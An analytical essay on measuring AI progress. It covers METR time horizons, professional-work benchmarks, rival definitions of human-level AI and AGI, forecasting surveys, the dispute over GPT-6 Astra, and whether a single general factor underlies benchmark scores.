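METR's results for GPT-5 do not fit the independent-steps picture, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of work. If that were true, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR measured 25 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result in all six attempts. GPT-5's failures came largely from particular obstacles that it could not get past, rather than from bad luck accumulating over many steps, so running it again on those tasks does not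 help.

Repair also depends on something that reveals the mistake. In software, crashes and failed tests often do this, but a weak marketing plan produces no error message.

### How far the horizon varies between kinds of work

METR's main set is almost entirely software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though often with rougher data. Horizons were growing exponentially in other domains too, but from very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. According to the January list of limitations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the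 real world.

Those figures are now old, and computer use has improved a great deal. OpenAI reports that on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by about seven percentage points and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, down from 75. Agents can evidently sustain long sessions at a screen. But these times measure how long the agent took, not how long a person would take, so nobody can use the result to work out a time horizon or how much of the old gap remains. If the 2025 ratio still held, a week-long horizon in software would correspond to between 24 minutes and an hour of screen work.

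Even within software, a task's length does not always predict its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it, though price should be a decent proxy for hours of work. One of the method's main authors admits in METR's January list to having no explanation for this.

### Work that a client would accept

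AI systems look weaker on freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Many of these produce files that a program cannot grade, so human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge that a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

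The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5, a model from June 2026, reached 15.8%, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The top score has risen sixfold, partly because of better software around the models, but the best agent still fails more than five projects in six. The index is strict because it compares each result with a professional's finished work, which a second freelancer would probably not match every time either. It also tests skills other than planning, so an agent that cannot see that a chair in its 3D model is floating above the floor will fail even if it planned the job well.

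Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) built *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work whose outcomes a computer can check, with contributions from more than 300 experts across 55 fields. They built it because high benchmark scores had not led to much economically valuable use of AI in many professions, which they blame largely on the benchmarks. In June, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reported that leading models fully passed, on average, less than 1% of the hardest tier.

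The later public version has 122 tasks and is not limited to that tier. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. Only four tasks separate first place from fourth. Gemini's average score was 77.4%, much higher than its pass rate, which suggests that it often did most of a job but got part of it wrong. In work such as accounting, a partly correct result earns little credit. The tasks come from professional work, so a qualified person should be able to do them, but the agents' pass rates do not show how often that person would pass every automatic check.

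In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six of the newest models tasks done by staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of benchmark results. This is one organisation judging by its own standard, but the test avoids a common problem with benchmarks, where developers can train their models on tasks much like those in the test.

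### Research inside the AI companies

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

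Two months later, OpenAI published success rates in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which Udinmwen (2026) summarises in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model. The September claim can still be true, because agents could do some clearly defined tasks that last days and still fail more than half of the shorter ones that researchers actually give them. But a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most for that mix of work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

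In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates an even larger gap using the 80% horizon. Naam estimates from company data that this horizon is about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's results to the same models gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

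The direction of the gap is convincing, but its size depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. Some tasks that employees hand to an agent are probably impossible as stated, or need access that the agent lacks. If 15% of the tasks are like this, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are, the agent has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Critics of Naam's essay raised the problem of impossible tasks, and METR similarly notes that if 2% of the tasks in its tests were broken, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. The gap at a 50% success rate is less sensitive to this problem, and it is still more than tenfold.

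METR has seen the same pattern on a smaller scale. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole rather than relying only on automatic tests.

### What remains

AI systems are now weakest at long-horizon planning when nobody can quickly tell whether the work is going well. METR's November update included some tasks of this type, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have still improved at designing evaluations. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task, and Faisal reports that it now rates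 Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". With so few tasks, it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at this type of work.

Part of the reason is how developers train the models. They improve coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer has checked, but such checks are difficult when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Direct tests of planning with late feedback are rare, and Mollick stopped the newsletter business before it had any customers. Direct tests of memory are also rare. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, whereas most office work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. None of the tasks in the set METR described in January involved a back-and-forth with a person. A three-year horizon therefore leaves open whether an AI could run a three-year project without regular feedback from a manager.

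METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies early that year were significantly weaker at challenges that called for strategic judgment, stealth or modelling an adversary. But where progress was easy to verify, they completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, including finding security vulnerabilities. The argument that AI cannot manage long tasks is therefore least reassuring about the technical side of hacking, where an agent can test each attempt and try again.

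## Do the published definitions of human-level AI pick out one point?

The published definitions of human-level AI describe different points, and an AI with uneven abilities can reach those points years apart. A full definition would specify which people the AI has to match, on which tasks and on how many of them, at what cost, and with what tools. Most definitions specify only two or three of these.

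### A grid instead of a line

In "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) rate AI systems on a grid of generality and performance. A system is either narrow, like a chess program, or general, able to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and learn new ones. For performance, an "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The percentiles cover only people who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent adults.

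On this grid, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is Superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they counted as Emerging AGI overall.

The grid defines the people a system is compared with more clearly than the tasks. A system's rating is the lowest level it reaches across "most" tasks, and the 2024 paper gives no number for "most". Its authors expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people have gaps too. They do not list the tasks, and they say that whether the people in the comparison should have tools may depend on the task. For instance, a useful test of a self-driving car would compare it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology.

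Morris and colleagues also place other people's definitions of AGI on the grid, at widely different levels. A 2023 claim that chatbots were already AGI fits the Emerging level, several well-known academic definitions fit Competent, and OpenAI's fits Exceptional. People therefore use "AGI" for abilities ranging from slightly better than an unskilled person's to those of the top 1% of skilled adults.

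### Ten abilities and a total

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead required AI to equal a well-educated adult in both range of mental abilities and level of skill. To make this testable, they used Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on test scores. They chose ten abilities worth ten points each, adapted tests that psychologists give to people, and counted 100 points as AGI.

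| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage means keeping new information, such as the name of someone met yesterday or the plot of a film seen last weekend, and neither model could do it. On retrieval, both earned points for producing ideas fluently and none for avoiding invented facts. Both models are now well out of date, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two on the project's website.

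A model can make up for a missing memory by rereading a huge record of earlier work, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) differs on both tools and the human comparison group. It proposes comparing the AI with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would work with the same instructions and tools as the AI.

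Another problem is that these tests were made for humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standardised test gives repeatable scores, but that nobody has established that its items measure the same thing in a machine. A person who repeats a long list of words in reverse order shows good working memory, whereas a language model may still have the whole list in its input.

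### Most economically valuable work

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AI counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than humans at "most economically valuable work". People already measure economic work, but economists can count it by hours, wages or number of tasks, and the threshold for "most" could differ with each method. The charter does not specify which humans, so it is unclear whether a system that outperformed the typical accountant but not a good one would count. It is also unclear whether physical work is included. Morris and colleagues guess that it is not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI has elsewhere described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and it reportedly discussed a third test, $100 billion in profit, with Microsoft.

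Forecasters have needed more precise wording because they ask people to estimate when AI will reach human level. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that set the threshold at machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) kept the stricter wording of the earlier AI Impacts surveys, which requires machines to do every task better and at lower cost than human workers.

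| Definition | Which people | Which tasks, and how many | Cost | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues, 2024) | Median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks | Open | Depends on the task |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | All tests of ten mental abilities | Open | Can mask a weakness |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Open | Open |
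| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Median person paid to do the task in 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Open | Open |
| Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Below that of human workers | Machines work "unaided" |
| ARC Prize | "A human" | Learning any skill a human can | As efficient as a human | Open |

The cost of human performance is also hard to define, because it can be calculated in different ways. ARC Prize paid the people who tested its puzzle games about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents at the household electricity rate. If an AI had to be as cheap as a person, its target would be about 19,000 times lower based on energy than based on pay.

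### Five abilities, four dates

These choices affect the date at which an AI system counts as human-level. Suppose five abilities matter, and a system passes the median human expert on them in months 0, 6, 12, 30 and 60.

| Rule for "human level" | Month in which the system meets it |
|---|---|
| Any one of the five abilities | 0 |
| Most of them (three of five) | 12 |
| At least 80% of them | 30 |
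| All of them | 60 |

Everyone in this example agrees on the facts, the experts used for comparison and the list of abilities, yet the date of human-level AI still varies by five years. Comparing AI with typical adults instead of experts changes the date again. AI then reaches the human level earlier in every ability, but by different amounts, because experts are much better than other people at reading X-rays and barely better at counting mugs.

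Real AI systems have also reached human level on different tasks at different times. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems passed documented expert baselines on a growing set of well-specified tasks between 2023 and 2026, including graduate-level science questions. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that the loose definitions used to seem harmless because an AI that progressed smoothly from preschooler to high schooler to PhD graduate would have met all of them at about the same time. In the example, all five crossings would then fall within a single month.

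### Why an average does not settle it

Averaging the abilities replaces five crossings with one, but correctly calculated averages can put that crossing at different times, depending on the scale. Suppose that in month 12 the system works at 8, 2, 1, ½ and ⅛ times the speed of the median expert on its five abilities. Its average speed is 2.3 times the expert's, which puts it well past human level. But the same system takes ⅛, ½, 1, 2 and 8 times as long as the expert, an average of 2.3 times as long, which puts it well short. If the scale counts doublings of speed (+3, +1, 0, −1 and −3), the average is exactly zero and the system has just reached human level.

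Benchmark designers have to make this kind of choice. On each level of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, a player's efficiency is the number of actions people needed divided by the number the player needed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score squares this ratio because a player who took twice as many actions as people would otherwise still earn half the credit. An AI that matched people on half the levels and needed twice as many actions on the rest would score 75% without the squaring and 62.5% with it.

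The total score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten abilities equally and say that other schemes could be reasonable. GPT-5 scores highest in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. If those three counted as one ability out of eight, its total would drop from 57% to 47%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to ordinary averaging because it lets a high score make up for a low one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, penalizes low scores much more, and a harmonic mean penalizes them more still. For GPT-5, Fourati gets 58% with the ordinary average (one percentage point above the published total), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean.

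The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive constant, and making the constant a thousand times smaller would halve the result. On the published scores, raising memory storage from 0% to 30% would lift GPT-5's ordinary average by three points, to 60%, but its geometric mean from 16% to 54%. Fourati has a point about bottlenecks, since an assistant that forgets everything overnight cannot do some jobs. But GPT-5 was useful for plenty of others, so the overall score of 0% that it would get without the constant describes it poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no memory storage, and they recommend publishing the individual scores alongside the total.

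### Two wordings, seventy years apart

The AI Impacts survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2024 shows how much wording can matter, even to specialists. It was conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

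An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a complicated task, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. One possible cause is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents also estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Imagining particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although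 the question told them not to.

Another change in wording had a large effect. People who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away.

The forecasts were not consistent with one another either. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years after the forecast date for machines being able to do every task. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. Different people answered the different questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, a forecast date for "human-level AI" means little without the exact question respondents were asked.

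### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 the argument was about a system people could use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts.

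Four days later AGI Society observed that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, including Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The comparison settled little, because the evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Astra did have scores on some benchmarks, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, but there was no agreed score at which AGI begins.

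One proposal does have a pass mark. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. This applies the 80% rule from the five-ability example to a specific list. Forrester complains that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, had switched to a harder standard. The two standards do measure different things, since a system could match a well-educated adult in every ability and still fail at work that only exceptional people can do.

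An earlier list by Marcus shows how much a definition of human-level AI depends on the choice of tasks. The list had five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Astra has done the last kind of work, on the Navier–Stokes proof, but it would need a robot body to cook. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels for a similar reason.

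The experts interviewed in Musser's Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, disagreed mainly about which property counts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general but not very good. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, a standard that today's models fail however well they perform. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

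Similar disagreements had occurred throughout the year. *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (Duraisamy, 2026) describes a Nature article in which four academics argued that human-level machine intelligence had already arrived by any reasonable criteria, if "general" means breadth and depth rather than perfection. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd) compares the models of early 2026 with several definitions and reaches different answers. The models clearly failed the definition that requires employers to prefer the AI to a person for almost any job.

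ARC Prize built its human baseline from about 500 members of the public. The model Astra beat that baseline, but the foundation declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the world.

The AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, written during a similar argument over OpenAI's o3 in 2025, contends that AGI marks no sudden change in what AI systems are like or how they affect the world. It concludes that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses, regulators and safety researchers nothing to act on. The Astra episode fits this view quite well, since Huang's post did not change what the model could do. Morris and colleagues are less sure that thresholds make no difference, and in 2024 they thought that reaching Competent AGI might bring rapid social change.

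### Undefined, or only vague

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, takes the most sceptical position and argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot serve as a definition. People differ enormously in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no official list of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities and no fixed limit on resources. Even if researchers agreed on a representative human, that person would not be general in any formal sense, because human abilities suit a fairly narrow range of circumstances. Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false, until someone specifies the set of tasks, how often each comes up, how performance is measured and what resources are allowed.

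The paper also contains a proof that small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. If 1% of the tasks change, the share that a system gets right can fall by at most one percentage point, so only a system close to the pass mark could drop below it. If every task changes slightly, the share can fall sharply. For example, the nearly perfect 15-puzzle model failed on a board one move from completion.

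Majumdar is right that the phrase "human-level AI" has no fixed reference on its own. The same argument suggests a remedy, which is to fill in the four blanks, and the 2019 survey wording did much of this. But people can sensibly fill them in in many ways, and because AI abilities are uneven, each way gives a different date.

In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues accept that AI abilities will probably stay uneven but keep the term AGI. They treat AGI as a capability floor, meaning a system's level on its weakest ability in a chosen set, with other abilities much higher. They think a system with a very low floor is unlikely to affect society much, even if it has some great strengths, because most consequential work needs at least a little memory and planning. In the five-ability example, the floor reaches the expert median in month 60.

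The floor is a real property of a system, but it depends on which abilities are on the list. Adding a sixth ability can lower it but never raise it. "Levels of AGI" also rates a system by its lowest level across *most* tasks, which would ignore the worst one or two of the five abilities and bring the date forward to month 30 or month 12. The floor also leaves out a system's strengths by design. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a very uneven AI could transform society long before its floor reaches AGI, and that this could surprise anyone who tracks only the floor.

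Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends the idea differently, arguing that a vague region can still be a clear destination from far away. The five-ability example supports this. Thirty years before month 0, the loosest rule will be met in 30 years and the strictest in 35, so "human-level AI in about three decades" describes both well. In month 12, the loosest rule was met a year ago and the strictest is still four years from being met, so people can no longer tell from the phrase "human-level AI" what to expect.

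Toner uses almost the same image, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud", and thinks AI is now inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. On that view, Irving's defence works for the researchers who set out towards human-level AI decades ago, but it is much less useful to a company that plans to hand its safety research to a "roughly human-level" system and has to recognise when it has one.

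## Would one general ability behind all the scores restore a single threshold?

If one underlying quantity determined how well an AI does at everything, the choice of tasks would matter much less, and "human level" could be a position on a single scale. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is evidence for such a quantity. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

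The same pattern in people's test scores led the psychologist Charles Spearman to propose a "general intelligence", or g, in 1904. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. The share is usually higher in language models.

### How much one factor explains

Factor analysis is the usual way to look for such a quantity. The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, rescales the columns to have the same spread, and measures how strongly each pair of columns correlates. The researcher then calculates a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations. A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models.

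In the newest large analysis, *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that a single weighted sum of twelve test scores captured 79.4% of their variation. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and cover 96 model configurations (the same model at two reasoning settings counts twice) with scores on all twelve tests, which range from scientific knowledge to paid professional work. The scores were rescaled so that each test contributes one unit of variation, and the best weighted sum, called the first component, captured 9.53 of the twelve units. If the tests had nothing in common, it would capture little more than one unit, or about 8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would exceed 1.79 units only one time in twenty. The second component captured 0.91 units, below the 1.57 required to stand out from chance, so by this rule there is only one factor.

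Most other studies also found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one across 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across 156. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports one even among creativity tests. An early exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

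| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (of the variation the tests share) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
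| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation in scores, but that up to three explained more than would be expected by chance. Zhu mentions a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight factors.

Part of the general factor just reflects the passage of time. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Models that far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any test.

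Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the score that a model's release date would predict. When Krakauer did so, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data it fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variation that the tests share, though the uncertainty range includes no fall at all. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, corrected for model size instead, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial general factor remains after all three corrections.

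Krakauer also argues that the general factor weakened after September 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On four tests, its share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among later ones. However, the later group included only four models, and the factor still dominates in Zhu's larger and more recent sample.

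### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned these correlations into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. An AI whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to many scores at once gives estimates of all three quantities and allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, much as a chain of shared opponents links two chess players who have never met.

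Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, which is impressive for one number per model. They acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity.

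The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and describes a value on its own as meaningless. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out, the highest value was Claude Fable 5's 162.5. The index doesn't show whether that is above or below a person's ability. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the method reflects how hard tasks are for AIs, not how hard they are for people. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for limits on AI. Perplexity would also need a human reference point from another source.

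### Perfect correlation, scattered crossings

Suppose the general factor were perfect, so that a model's score on any task i depended only on its general ability, g:

score on task i = a_i + b_i × g

Here a_i is the score of a model with g = 0, and b_i is the number of points that each extra unit of g adds. Let h_i be the human line, the score of a stated group of people on that task. AI reaches the human line when a_i + b_i × g equals h_i. Solving for g gives the crossing point:

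g_i = (h_i − a_i) / b_i

These crossing points can be anywhere. If every b_i is positive, the models' scores on any two tasks correlate perfectly, whatever the values of a_i and h_i. A factor analysis of AI scores does not use the human lines, so its result would be the same if people became twice as good at half of the tasks.

Suppose people score 10 points on each of three tasks, and each unit of g adds one point to a model's score (b = 1). A model with g = 0 scores 8 on task A, 5 on task B and 1 on task C.

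| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI with g = 2 | **10** | 7 | 3 |
| AI with g = 5 | 13 | **10** | 6 |
| AI with g = 9 | 17 | 14 | **10** |

The crossings are at g = 2, 5 and 9. If g grows by 2 a year, AI matches people on task B a year and a half after task A, and on task C two years after that. One factor explains all the variation between models in this example, but the crossings still span 3.5 years. When AI matches people on task C, it is seven points ahead of them on task A. Unequal slopes can spread the crossings further. If each unit of g added only half a point on task C, the last crossing would be at g = 18, and the span would be eight years.

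Epoch's curved formula gives the same result in a different form. If people score a fraction h on a benchmark, AI matches them at capability C = D + ln(h / (1 − h)) / α, where ln is the natural logarithm. When people average 50%, this means AI matches them when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. If people get everything right, AI never matches them under this formula, because the curve approaches 100% without reaching it.

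All the crossings would coincide only if a single value of g gave the human score on every task. In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in effect tested this by adding groups of people to Ho and colleagues' framework as if they were models.

On technical and scientific benchmarks, capability rose with expertise, from 0.55 for average people to 1.54 for skilled generalists, 2.54 for experts in the relevant field and 4.53 for top performers. GPT-5, at 2.81, was slightly above the individual experts. But the lab got this order only by leaving out eight of the 38 benchmarks, on which different things are hard for people and for AI. With those included, average people were rated more capable than either the generalists or the experts.

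This happened because the groups had taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people and were hard for AI. The generalists had mostly taken hard science tests such as GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice. People with or working towards a PhD in another field got 21.9% on it, slightly worse than guessing. Missing data explains part of the anomaly. When the lab filled some of the gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, though average people still ranked too high. Most groups also had only two to four scores, so the exact values are uncertain even with the estimates added.

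The lab's clear sequence of human levels depends on leaving out the tests where AI's profile is least like a person's, and it covers only benchmark performance. A reader of the lab's post objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable, which would be odd if AI had really passed them all by 2025.

### What the general factor leaves out

Real general factors also leave some of the variation in scores unexplained, so two models with the same general score can have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis in which the largest component captured only about half of the variation. A second component, of borderline significance, separated models good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end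 were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end all came from OpenAI.

Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude models had consistently done better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores predicted. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was no more than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These versions cannot show whether AI as a whole is improving faster at mathematics or at software engineering, because the method makes every domain's scores rise at the same overall pace.

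Krakauer looked for specialities by removing the general factor from five tests and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. That average follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. Removing a component that weights five tests about equally leaves each model with remainders that add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation close to −1/4. The average is therefore weak evidence for the specialisation that Krakauer infers beneath the general factor. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53), although 19 models is a small sample for such conclusions.

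Zhu measured how much a single number leaves out by hiding each benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, though those methods fitted the data less well. A single number therefore accounts for most of the variation, though the additional factors do add a modest amount.

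All of these datasets consist mainly of general-purpose models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its field. A general score would be a poor guide to the abilities of an AI built mainly for hacking or biology.

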